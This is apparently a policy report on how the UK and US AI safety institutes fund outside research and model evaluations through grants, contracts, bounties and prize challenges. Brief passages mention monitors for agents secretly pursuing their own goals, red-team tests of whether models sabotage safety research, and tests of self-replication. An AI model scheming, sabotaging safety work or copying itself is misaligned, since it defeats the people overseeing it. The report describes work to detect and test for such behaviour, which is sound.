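Computing credits let academics test ideas that they might otherwise have left as theory, because experiments on large models can cost more than a university department can afford. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, recipients can also get credits for using models through their developers' APIs, and can discuss ideas with an AISI researcher.

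### One project, from call to result

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University received an Alignment Project grant to make the training of AI models more predictable. During training, a procedure called an optimiser adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Many different sets of numbers can produce similarly low errors, and it is hard to predict which set the optimiser will reach. This matters for safety because two models with equally good training scores could behave differently in a new situation.

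Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, had already developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, designed so that the chance of reaching any particular solution follows a known probability distribution. The grant pays for testing it at a meaningful scale. The team will check whether a change to the attention blocks, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, makes training faster. They will also study whether they can use the optimiser's predictability to control training, for example by steering it away from simple but misaligned solutions. The project's value for safety depends mostly on this last step, which is also the most speculative.

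The call opened on 30 July 2025, and first applications were due by 10 September. Shortlisted teams had until 15 October to submit full proposals, and AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November. Irving was still looking for money on 27 November, and AISI announced the awards publicly in February 2026.

AISI has not yet announced any results from the Stanford project. It recommended that projects last six months to two years, so one that began in March 2026 would finish between September 2026 and March 2028.

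Irving has since explained grants like this one in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also produces a podcast. He argued that the world has never put the best researchers from other fields to work on alignment, so fairly easy discoveries may remain. The same reasoning fits a grant to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Grants to newcomers are risky, so even if most of these projects failed, that would not show that the programme was a mistake.

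### How much went to evaluation

Only two of the 20 Systemic Safety projects have evaluation in their titles. One, at Oxford, is on the safety of AI agents that operate a computer. The other, at King's College London, studies how well groups of agents cooperate. Perhaps three more involve testing how models behave, including one on whether models can work out where a photograph was taken. The rest are resilience research, which aims to help society cope with AI rather than to measure a model's abilities. They cover subjects such as AI in courts, disinformation during emergencies and safety in hazardous workplaces.

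If those five projects each received the maximum, they cost £1 million. Counting the whole Challenge Fund as evaluation would bring the total to £6 million, one-sixth of the roughly £36 million offered across the three programmes. The real figure is probably lower because the Challenge Fund also covered alignment and resilience, though some of the 60 alignment projects may produce new tests. Separately from these grants, AISI has offered a bounty for new evaluations.

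The Systemic Safety projects were under way by June 2025 and had a year to run, so most should have finished by about mid-2026. AISI's public accounts of the programme list the teams and their aims but no finished work, though individual teams may well have published their own papers. Alignment Project teams can deliver papers, code, experiments or prototypes, and must send AISI a final report, but the application rules don't commit AISI to publishing it.

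It is also unclear whether any of this work has entered AISI's own tests. AISI told Challenge Fund applicants that their research "could be applied to real world model testing", and the licence in the Alignment Project's terms would make it easy to use the research this way. But in its accounts of the three programmes, AISI hasn't identified a test that came out of a grant. So far, there is only weak evidence that the grants have influenced AI testing.

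### Comparable funding elsewhere

CAISI doesn't appear to run an equivalent programme of open research grants. Matching the Alignment Project would take more than three years of CAISI's entire $10 million budget. In Canada, CIFAR awarded over $1 million in March 2026 for research on the social side of AI safety. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's backers, also runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on subjects including mathematical proof that software behaves as specified.

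Developers also have their own fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its calls for proposals included biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. One recipient, the external evaluator Apollo Research, proposed monitors to detect AI agents that are secretly pursuing their own goals.

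The Alignment Project was large by the standards of 2025. Its initial funding was £15 million (about $20 million), while Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

### Why the second round did not open

When AISI announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open that summer, and the programme's website still gave that date in March. By August, AISI had updated the website to say, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

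The most likely explanation is that AISI lost the people who ran the programme. In 2026 Irving and other members of the alignment team left to found Resolution, a California nonprofit that works on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Irving and the alignment team had reviewed the first round's applications. The 60 existing grants also need continuing attention. But neither AISI nor Resolution has publicly linked the departures to the missing round. A shortage of money is another possible cause, since the first round needed £12 million from new backers even after the shortlist was complete.

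Resolution soon announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), more than four times the value of the whole Alignment Project, which Resolution's founders had left. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute was still recruiting for its alignment team, including someone to lead its work on the risks of AI agents.

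## How do institutes work with outside evaluation organisations?

AISI's research grants provide at most £6 million for evaluation. AISI has committed more than that to contracts with companies and nonprofits that build and run tests, and some of those relationships are older than the institute.

### The partners of 2023

In June 2023 the British technology department had only one researcher who specialised in advanced AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI later that year, had five months to prepare for the Bletchley summit, so it looked for organisations that already knew how to test models. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, also argued in the Taskforce's first progress report (2023) that a neutral third party should develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies might end up "marking their own homework".

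Hogarth named six partners that September. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would assess risks from models slightly more advanced than current ones, with help from Redwood Research and RAND, also nonprofits. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, would study how AI might change hacking. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined the Taskforce on secondment to design tests of models' social effects. The Center for AI Safety would connect the Taskforce with other scientists.

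The Taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October, according to Hogarth's second report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*. OpenMined, a nonprofit and one of the five new partners, lists the others as Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific and Apollo Research.

"Partner" was a loose term that didn't show who received money. At least three of the 11 partners later won contracts. Gryphon Scientific won one in January 2024, according to BidStats' *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024). Faculty, a British AI company, won one that October to map how attackers could misuse closed models, according to Contracts Finder (2024). RAND's European arm won another, which Stotles, a site that tracks public contracts, describes as work on monitoring AI's risks to critical infrastructure.

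### METR and Apollo Research

ARC Evals, which has since become METR, still works with AISI. METR lists AISI as a funder alongside foundations and individual donors, without giving an amount, whereas it describes its work for the European AI Office as a contract for technical assistance. AISI therefore seems to be supporting METR's research in general rather than ordering particular tests, which is close to orchestration as Abbott and colleagues define it.

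METR publishes its research under its own name. Its best-known finding, summarised in its *Why donate?*, is that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. AISI has since used the same kind of measure in its cyber tests, where that length has been doubling every few months. So the evaluator may also influence the institute.

METR also holds a lot of confidential information from others. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, covering its funding and policy work as well as unreleased models. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on a model know which developer it belongs to, and they discuss it by code name.

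Computer Weekly reported that the Taskforce brought in Apollo Research to help it understand how people might lose control of AI systems. Any payment to Apollo and the terms on publishing results do not appear to be public. AISI now does related work itself, and by April 2026 its red team was testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Apollo has taken money from the developers' joint fund.

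### Irregular and Epoch AI

AISI's dealings with Irregular, an AI security company then called Pattern Labs, are much better documented. In January 2024 AISI hired the company, without a competitive tender, to advise on cyber tests and safeguards. The work was due to start within three weeks. AISI later raised the price from £195,434 to £293,151, according to Contracts Finder (2024).

Two more contracts began on 17 September 2024, each lasting up to nine months and worth just under £460,000. Under one of them, the company had to plan a set of tests for abilities that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. According to Contracts Finder (2024), it also had to explain why the set was comprehensive, design the tests, and comment on other evaluations the department produced. This gave an outside firm a say in both what AISI should measure and how.

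For the other contract, the company supplied a team to look for new attacks on models' safeguards and ways to block them. The team met an AISI researcher every week. The description on Contracts Finder (2024) lists reports, code and collections of harmful requests that the supplier "may produce". The two sides were to agree the precise requirements at the start. The arrangement sounds more like a joint research team than the delegation it was on paper.

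In early 2026 AISI and Irregular jointly reported that models succeeded more often on cyber tests when evaluators let them process more tokens. They published this at least eight months after the 2024 contracts were due to end, so it is unclear whether those contracts paid for the work. The contract notices don't cover publication rights, though these results were made public.

In 2024 AISI funded Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, to conduct interviews rather than develop a test. Epoch asked AI researchers when AI might automate their own work, why their predictions differed, and how an evaluator could test for the relevant abilities. It published the results, and AISI reposted them on its own site. AISI's summary doesn't give the amount of funding.

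### What AISI buys, and from whom

In early 2024 AISI often approached a single supplier. It hired FutureHouse to build tests of what models can do in biology when they have software tools (Find a Tender, 2024). AISI's stated reason was that, for technical reasons, no other organisation could supply the work. It gave the same reason in Find a Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* for hiring Turing Innovations, the trading arm of the Alan Turing Institute. Each award attracted one bid, but that is weak evidence of a shortage of suppliers when the buyer hasn't advertised the work.

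Hiring an evaluator directly is faster than taking bids. Contracts Finder (2024) shows that AISI hired Gray Swan directly on 15 January 2024 for work that began two weeks later. Bids for Irregular's second and third contracts closed in early June 2024, but work didn't start until mid-September.

Contracts also let AISI get a large job done without hiring permanent staff for it. In 2025 it gave the company SpecOps a seven-week contract, worth almost £1 million, to supply simulated computer networks for testing models' hacking skills. Each task had to come with a working solution, an automatic grader and an estimate of the human expertise it required, according to Contracts Finder (2025). SpecOps was not allowed to test the tasks on any model whose use was being logged. AISI bought similar networks from Hack The Box, and Stotles notes that they had to work with Inspect, AISI's testing software.

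AISI has also tried to enlarge the market. In December 2024 it hired the consultancy Capgemini for £1.875 million to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace" (Contracts Finder, 2025). Two months earlier it had hired Smarter Society to administer a fund for buying outside evaluations, because it wanted "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (Contracts Finder, 2025). That contract was worth £2.3 million, which is a lot for five months of administration, so the sum presumably included money to pass on to evaluators.

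Competition appears to have grown. In July 2025 AISI chose Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, as its partner for research and tests on cyber abilities and autonomy. AISI received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, according to Find a Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%. But some specialist work still has only one bidder. Find a Tender records that SaferAI, a French organisation, won a £63,543 contract that October without competition, again for technical reasons.

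The table gives the value of 14 awards for tests and related research. AISI may have made others.

| Supplier | Work | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities (two awards) | Hacking puzzles; research and tests on cyber abilities and autonomy | £545,000; £2.5 million, rising to £5 million | Contracts Finder; Find a Tender |
| Irregular (three awards) | Cyber tests and safeguards research | £1.2 million in total | Contracts Finder |
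| SpecOps | Simulated networks for cyber tests | £999,600 | Contracts Finder |
| Hack The Box | Simulated infrastructure networks | £590,500 | Stotles |
| Gray Swan (two awards) | Cyber tests and safeguards | £568,770 in total | Contracts Finder; BidStats |
| RAND Europe | Methods for monitoring risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | Stotles |
| Faculty | Mapping misuse of closed models | £298,630 | Contracts Finder |
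| Gryphon Scientific | Analysis for AISI's safety programmes | £268,000 | BidStats |
| FutureHouse | Biology tests | £235,084 | Find a Tender |
| Turing Innovations | Red-teaming with human experts | £160,750 | Find a Tender |

These awards total between £7.7 million and £10.2 million, depending on how much of its larger contract Rethink Priorities receives. Rethink Priorities accounts for between 39% and 54% of the total, so AISI also depends quite heavily on one supplier.

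Procurement notices don't include a supplier's total income, so it is harder to tell how far the suppliers depend on AISI. But the timing of the contracts suggests a problem for small firms. Gray Swan's first contract ended in March 2024 and its second began in late June. Irregular waited nearly five months between its first contract and the next two. An evaluator has to pay its staff during these gaps, and AI developers are the obvious alternative customers. If AISI wants evaluators that can risk displeasing developers, longer contracts might help more than larger ones.

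### CAISI's consortium and the federal laboratories

CAISI could not afford to buy on this scale. At full value, Rethink Priorities' larger contract is worth about two-thirds of CAISI's annual budget.

CAISI's broadest link with outside organisations is a consortium that NIST set up in 2024. It began with more than 200 members, including developers, universities and evaluators. METR belongs to it but doesn't name any US federal body among its funders. For METR at least, membership seems to bring contacts and a chance to be heard in Washington more than income.

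CAISI can get scarce skills from other parts of the government. Its TRAINS Taskforce includes the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which employ specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological threats. CAISI therefore does not need to find a private supplier for such work, but relying on the laboratories does less to build up evaluators outside government. It is unclear whether CAISI pays private evaluators, or how much.

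### Staff, secrets and two sets of paymasters

An institute can weaken the organisations it relies on by hiring researchers they need. By September 2023 the Taskforce's staff included researchers with experience at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, both of which were also its partners. People with these skills were scarce, so each one an institute hired may have left one fewer for outside evaluators. AISI had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). Some recruits will have come from developers or universities, though, and the institute has also funded evaluators.

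Contractors also learn details of tests that developers would like to know. BidStats' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* (2024) describes Gray Swan's second contract, which was to build hacking scenarios that would not be public. A firm that writes such tests and also works for a developer has to keep the two kinds of work separate. AISI's ban on logging addresses accidental leaks through a model, but employees may still remember the questions.

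METR has gone furthest in addressing concerns about funding. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of the leading ones or at those employees' direction. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models. METR says it discloses in its reports any conflicts of interest it can't resolve. Refusing cash removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on developers for access and for computing that would otherwise be expensive.

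That dependence became more visible in autumn 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. By October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

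Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank regulator because a bank can't dismiss its regulator, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff. METR's page lists only 27 technical staff, not counting its leaders. If the six METR staff working at Anthropic are all technical, that one developer takes up more than a fifth of those 27.

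Gyges's other objection is that METR is socially close to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. The ties don't show that METR has softened a finding, but auditors have these rules because outsiders can rarely tell when an auditor has done so.

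Government funding partly addresses these problems, and AISI trusts METR enough to want it to review an incident in AISI's own testing. But government backing does not settle which evaluators count as neutral. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. An institute that relies on those evaluators could face the same criticism.

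*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that developers pay fees into a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. It argues that AI safety claims now rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies select. That overlooks the tests AISI and CAISI run themselves, but it is a fair description of much of the private market. Under the plan, a developer could no longer pick a lenient auditor, but it could still decline to join because the fees would be voluntary.

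## When should an institute use a grant, a contract, a cooperative agreement or a bounty?

How an institute pays outsiders to build a test affects who owns the test, who sees it and who loses money if the work fails. AISI has used grants, contracts and, in 2024–25, a bounty, under which it promised a payment for each piece of work that met published criteria. American agencies can also use cooperative agreements, which resemble grants except that agency staff take a substantial part in the work.

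### The American rules

The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 sorts federal spending by its main purpose. *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), the current text in the United States Code, requires an agency to use a procurement contract when it mainly wants property or services for the government's benefit or use. When the agency mainly wants to support a public purpose that Congress has authorised, it must use a cooperative agreement if it expects "substantial involvement" in the work and a grant if it does not. An agency may also choose a contract whenever it thinks one is appropriate, but it may not use a grant to make a purchase.

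If CAISI wants a set of hacking tests that only its own staff will run, it is making a purchase and needs a contract. If it wants a university to study why laboratories get different scores from the same model and publish the answer, it can give a grant. If NIST scientists will help design and run those experiments, the project needs a cooperative agreement instead. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses much the same test. It asks whether it will benefit only incidentally and whether its own project officer will take part.

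EPA also points out that the 1977 Act doesn't authorise spending. An agency needs a separate law for that. NIST's governing statute lets it make contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, so CAISI, as part of NIST, can use all three if it has the money.

A less familiar American instrument is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which allows a federal laboratory to share staff, equipment and inventions with an outside partner but not to pay it. NIST used a CRADA to enrol members of CAISI's consortium. A CRADA therefore suits joint research with a rich developer better than work with a small evaluator that needs an income.

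An "other transaction" is an agreement that is exempt from most procurement and grant rules. Congress authorises agencies individually to sign them, and the Commerce Department has this authority for its semiconductor programme. It isn't clear whether CAISI could use that authority to pay for AI tests, but a partner such as the Defense Department could sign the agreement instead.

Prizes are easier because a general law has let any federal agency run prize competitions since 2010, and NIST has run several. Under this law, only American citizens, permanent residents and organisations based in the United States can win cash. Entrants waive most claims against the government, and the government can't take rights in their inventions without their written consent. CAISI could probably run a bounty as a competition in which every entry that meets the standard wins. Entrants would have to read the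 terms closely. The *AIxCC Rules* (2024), for example, which covered a large cybersecurity contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let the agency change the rules at any time without notice.

### The British rules

Britain has no cooperative agreement and no equivalent of the US Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977. The choice between a grant and a contract depends on whether the department gets something in return for its money. If it is buying goods or services, the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, normally requires a competition above a threshold, which for central government is a little under £140,000 including VAT. The Act exempts some research for the public benefit and allows a direct award when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work.

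A department generally has to publish a notice before it makes a direct award. *International Resource* (2025) is one such notice, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department. AISI provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report and needed an organisation to recruit and pay the report's contributors.

A grant supports work that a department wants done but isn't buying, and it needs a basis in statute. DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard terms for projects that DSIT funds itself, gives section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 as the basis for the Alignment Project. Under the government's grants standard, departments should award grants by competition unless they can justify an exception, check recipients, and review each grant at least once a year. The government's model *Grant Funding Agreement* (2025) provides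 for annual review, whereas AISI reviews its Alignment Project grants every month.

Grants must also comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. Broadly, a grant is a subsidy if it gives a particular enterprise an economic advantage that could affect competition, investment or trade. A nonprofit can count as an enterprise when it sells services. A department can give an enterprise up to £315,000 over three financial years under lighter rules. The AI Security Institute discussed this threshold in several of its answers to Alignment Project applicants.

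DSIT's terms avoid most of the subsidy problem by requiring that the funded work be research, not commercial activity, and that recipients make sure the grant doesn't cross-subsidise anything they sell. These terms are awkward for an evaluator that hopes to build a test with public money and then charge developers to run it. Such an evaluator would at least need legal advice, and a contract might suit it better, because paying a market price for a service doesn't normally subsidise the supplier.

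Official records can blur the distinction between a grant and a purchase. DSIT's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), an entry on the government's procurement register, lists the department as "buyer" and the procurement method as "Other - GRANT". The bounty is even harder to classify. AISI planned to use the tests itself, so the payments look like small purchases, most of them far below the procurement threshold.

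### How the terms differ

The table compares the instruments using AISI's own terms where they are public, and general American practice for cooperative agreements.

| | Grant | Contract | Cooperative agreement | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the task | Applicant, with AISI's guidance | AISI | Agency and recipient together | AISI sets criteria; entrant designs the test |
| Who owns the result | Recipient; AISI gets a licence | AISI, in its contract with Faculty | Usually the recipient; agency gets a licence | Depends on the bounty's terms |
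| Secrecy | Weak | Strong | Moderate, if the terms restrict publication | Weak before acceptance |
| Speed | Up to 10 weeks from application to decision (Challenge Fund) | 12 days from bid deadline to award at best; over three months at worst | Usually months | 13 weeks from design deadline to last submission |
| Payment risk | Recipient spends first and claims later; AISI pays for honest failure | Supplier's at a fixed price, mostly AISI's at day rates | Similar to a grant | Entrant's, apart from £2,000 for computing |
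| Liability | Recipient covers the department's losses | Contract sets a limit | Mostly the recipient's | Entrant's, in American prizes |
| Who can apply | Universities, nonprofits, some companies | Qualified suppliers, or one chosen supplier | Whoever the funding notice allows | Individuals and organisations |

Ownership matters most when a test has to be kept from developers. Alignment Project recipients grant DSIT a licence to publish, sub-license and sell their work, but the licence doesn't stop recipients from showing that work to anyone else. The confidentiality clause covers only information belonging to the department.

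AISI's contract with Faculty reverses this. The order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), gives AISI ownership and Faculty a permanent licence. Faculty must notify AISI before reusing anything, and AISI can refuse with reasonable justification.

Contracts also allow more of the deal to be kept secret. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), an order for RAND Europe's work on infrastructure, is marked "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE" and treats the technical bid and cost breakdown as confidential. This protects the supplier's methods but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the price was fair.

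Payment in arrears is hard on a grant recipient, which has to pay its costs in full, submit a claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and then wait up to 30 days for payment after DSIT approves the claim. Money spent on the first of the month could take about two and a half months to come back, plus the time needed for DSIT's approval. The Treasury also has to approve the grant before any payment.

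Faculty was also paid monthly in arrears, but according to a rate card that set prices for its staff's time. If the work took longer than expected, AISI would therefore bear most of the extra labour cost unless it stopped the work. Faculty covered computing costs up to a limit, and the department paid anything above it.

A recipient of an Alignment Project grant has to cover any losses that its work causes the department, with no upper limit, while the department's own liability is limited to paying the grant. The department can change the scope of the work or the amount of money by giving reasonable notice, but the recipient can't change the work. Either side can leave with 30 working days' notice. Because the department has this much control and recipients have a monthly call with AISI staff, some of these grants would probably count as cooperative agreements in the United States.

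### A way to choose

An institute can narrow the choice by asking five questions in order. The questions about secrecy and ownership come first because their answers can rule out an instrument.

1. Must the test stay secret? If a leak would help an attacker, or let a developer train a model on the answers, the institute should use a contract with a supplier it has vetted, or do the work itself. A bounty would spread the idea among too many people.
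2. Does the institute need to own the test? A licence is enough to run it. The institute needs ownership, or an exclusive licence, only if it wants to stop the author from selling or publishing the test, and this again points to a contract.
3. Can the institute describe success in advance, precisely enough for a stranger to check it? If so, it can pay on delivery, through a fixed-price contract or a bounty. If not, a grant or a contract at day rates is safer, because payment on delivery would invite a dispute over what counts as delivery.
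4. How many people could do the work? With one capable supplier, the institute has to negotiate. With several, it can hold a competition. A bounty makes most sense when capable people exist but the institute doesn't know who they are.
5. Who can afford a failure? A large company can absorb a month of wasted work, but a three-person nonprofit may not survive it. If the best candidates are small, the institute should carry more of the risk, with a grant, payments in stages or money in advance.

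A cooperative agreement is worth considering when the answer to the third question rules out payment on delivery and the agency has knowledge that the recipient lacks. It also requires agency staff with time to spare, and CAISI may not have them.

The fourth answer can change quickly. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* records a £155,012 contract that Rethink Priorities won without competition in February 2024 because, the department said, nobody else could supply the tests. Less than seventeen months later, Rethink Priorities won its much larger contract against 17 other bids. The market may have grown in between, or the department may have been wrong the first time. An institute that relies on a single-supplier argument ought to check it again at each renewal.

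Competition can also be quick. AISI's larger contract with Rethink Priorities was an order under a government purchasing system for AI that suppliers join in advance. Contracts Finder shows that AISI used the same kind of arrangement in October 2024 to appoint an administrator for its fund for outside evaluations, 12 days after bids closed.

### AISI's evaluation bounty

AISI offered its bounty for tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The bounty also covered agent scaffolds, which are the prompts, tools and error-handling code that help a model carry out long tasks. METR advised on the programme.

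Applicants first submitted a design by 14 December 2024, a deadline AISI had extended from 30 November because of "higher-than-expected interest". A member of AISI's technical staff reviewed each submission, and AISI planned to send feedback by 19 January 2025. Applicants whose test designs reached the second stage received £2,000 for computing, then built the tests with comments from AISI. The final deadline was 15 March, but AISI hoped to receive most of the work a month earlier.

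AISI paid the main reward only for work that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100–£200 per hour of development, or £3,000–£15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. If the lowest-paid tasks earned the lowest hourly rate and the highest-paid tasks earned the highest, each task would take between 30 and 75 hours.

*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, set out the requirements for a test. It had to run on Inspect and score models automatically. Its developers had to show that a person or a leading model could complete at least one example, and to check by hand that technical faults weren't limiting models' performance. They also had to include a marker string so that AISI could detect whether the test had leaked into a model's training data. Once a reviewer approved a test, AISI added it to a private collection and took over its maintenance.

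Most of these requirements are easy for an outsider to check, but they mainly show that the software works, not that the test measures a dangerous ability. AISI only recommended consulting an expert, measuring one ability at a time and making the test hard enough, all of which bear on what the test measures. It handled this problem by having staff approve each design before anyone built it. AISI also paid something up front and commented on drafts, so the programme was closer to a set of small contracts than to an open reward.

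Black and colleagues also wanted some confidence that a test would stay challenging for 12 to 24 months. A test received in March 2025 would therefore need to stay challenging until sometime between March 2026 and March 2027. Many of the bounty's tests have probably become too easy already because models have improved so quickly since then.

AISI doesn't appear to have published the bounty's results, including the number of entries, the number of tests it accepted and the total it paid, so outsiders can't tell whether the bounty was good value. The £2.3 million contract to administer AISI's fund for outside evaluations ran over nearly the same months and gives a hint of the bounty's scale. But the procurement record doesn't name the bounty, and the fund may have paid for other things too.

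### What 20 tests might cost

No results are available, so this example relies on assumptions. Suppose 30 entrants reach the second stage and AISI accepts 20 of their tests, paying an average reward of £9,000, the middle of its published range. AISI would pay £60,000 for computing (30 × £2,000) and £180,000 in rewards (20 × £9,000). The total would be £240,000, or £12,000 per accepted test, excluding staff time.

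The cost per accepted test is £2,000 divided by the share of second-stage entrants who succeed, plus the average reward. If only 10 of the 30 succeed, the cost rises from £12,000 to £15,000. AISI could accept that increase, but the lower success rate hurts entrants much more. If each test takes 60 hours, the average reward of £9,000 works out at £150 an hour. An entrant's expected pay then falls from £100 an hour with a two-in-three chance of success to £50 with a one-in-three chance. At £50 an hour, an experienced security engineer would probably look for other work.

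Staff time adds to the cost. Assume that 200 people submit designs, each design takes an hour to review, each finished test takes 20 hours to review, and staff cost £60 an hour. Reviewing would then take 800 hours and cost £48,000, raising the total cost to £14,400 per accepted test.

*AI safety bounties*, a report on rewards for people who find faults in AI systems, estimates that a trial programme would cost $50,000 to $500,000 and take one to six months of project managers' time. The example involves building tests rather than finding faults, but it falls within both ranges, at about $320,000 and five months.

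AISI could obtain the same 20 tests through a fixed-price contract or a grant. For the contract, assume labour costs £150 an hour, computing costs £2,000 per test, and the supplier adds 20% for profit and the risk of delay. For the grant, assume a university charges £100 an hour and the same amount for computing, but only 14 of its 20 tests meet AISI's standard, because a grant recipient has to make reasonable progress but doesn't have to deliver a finished product. AISI's staff again spend 20 hours on each test, plus 150 hours specifying the contract and comparing bids, or 100 hours selecting and supervising the grant.

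| | Bounty | Fixed-price contract | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to outsiders | £240,000 | £264,000 | £160,000 |
| Accepted tests | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Payments per accepted test | £12,000 | £13,200 | £11,400 |
| AISI staff time | 800 hours | 550 hours | 500 hours |
| Total per accepted test | £14,400 | £14,850 | £13,600 |
| Total per accepted test if each takes 90 hours, not 60 | £18,900 | £14,850 | £19,200 |

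At 60 hours per test, the three totals are too close to justify choosing one option over another. The grant is cheapest only because the university charges a lower rate. At £150 an hour, the grant would cost about £17,900 per accepted test.

The last row shows what happens if the work takes 50% longer. The bounty costs more because AISI ties its rewards to development time. The grant's labour budget runs out after 13 tests, of which about nine are usable. The contract price stays the same, but the supplier has to cover another £90,000 of labour, more than twice the £44,000 it added for profit and risk. A large firm might accept the loss. A small one would probably ask for more money, do less careful work or stop, so the fixed price protects AISI only as far as the supplier can afford the loss.

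### How each instrument goes wrong

Grant-funded projects tend to drift towards papers, because researchers need publications, and a good paper about a test isn't the same as a test that AISI can run. Early signs include nobody at AISI having tried the code by the project's halfway point, and milestones that consist of workshops and drafts. Small organisations' problems often start with cash, so requests for advance payment deserve attention, as do repeated questions about which costs the grant covers. UK AISI had to publish guidance on eligible costs while the Challenge Fund was still taking applications.

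A grant can also make its recipient cautious. DSIT can stop payments and demand all its money back if it thinks progress is unsatisfactory, or if one of the recipient's employees "brings the Authority into disrepute". The recipient gets a chance to fix a problem that DSIT considers fixable, and there is no public sign that DSIT has used the clause to punish criticism. An evaluator might still reasonably seek legal advice before publishing a critical report.

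The usual danger with a contract is that the institute orders the wrong thing and the supplier delivers it. AI models improve so quickly that a test can become obsolete between specification and delivery. The institute can catch this early by running current models on the first few tasks. If the models pass most of them, that is a warning sign, and so is a change in price. AISI's first contract with Irregular rose in value by exactly 50%, the most that procurement rules then allowed for several kinds of change to a running contract. Additional work may have justified the increase, but it suggests that the original specification had to change.

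Cooperative agreements fail when the agency can't do its share of the work. The recipient then waits weeks for a decision that a grant would have let it make alone. If the agency turns out to be the only user of the result, it has in effect bought something without following procurement rules. Credit and blame also become harder to assign. If agency staff helped design a test and edited the conclusions, readers can't treat the evaluator's findings as independent confirmation of the agency's own.

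A bounty is most likely to fail at the review stage. Most entries arrive just before the deadline, and reviewing weak ones takes staff time away from testing models. AISI's extended deadline was a mild warning sign of this. Near-identical entries are a more serious sign, since they suggest that people are submitting whatever is easiest to build. The absence of established evaluators is also more serious, since they may have calculated that the expected hourly pay is too low.

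Even a well-run bounty leaves rejected tests in circulation. In the example above, ten entrants finish a test and receive only money for computing. AISI's staff have spent weeks helping to improve each test, but unless the terms forbid it, the entrant can publish it or offer it to a developer.

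## What do DARPA's prize challenges show about government competitions for AI security?

In a prize challenge, a government publishes a goal and a scoring method, lets entrants choose their approach, and pays those who score best. Like a bounty, it can attract capable people the government has never heard of. But it ranks entrants against each other, so an entrant can do good work and still win nothing. DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, has run two large challenges on automated software security.

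The first was the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, in which teams built systems that found, exploited and repaired software flaws without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the second challenge, calls the first a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture". The systems worked on simplified programs in a controlled testbed, so their success didn't show that they could protect the software that hospitals or power companies use.

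### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. This time the systems had to find and fix flaws in real open-source software, and they could use large language models.

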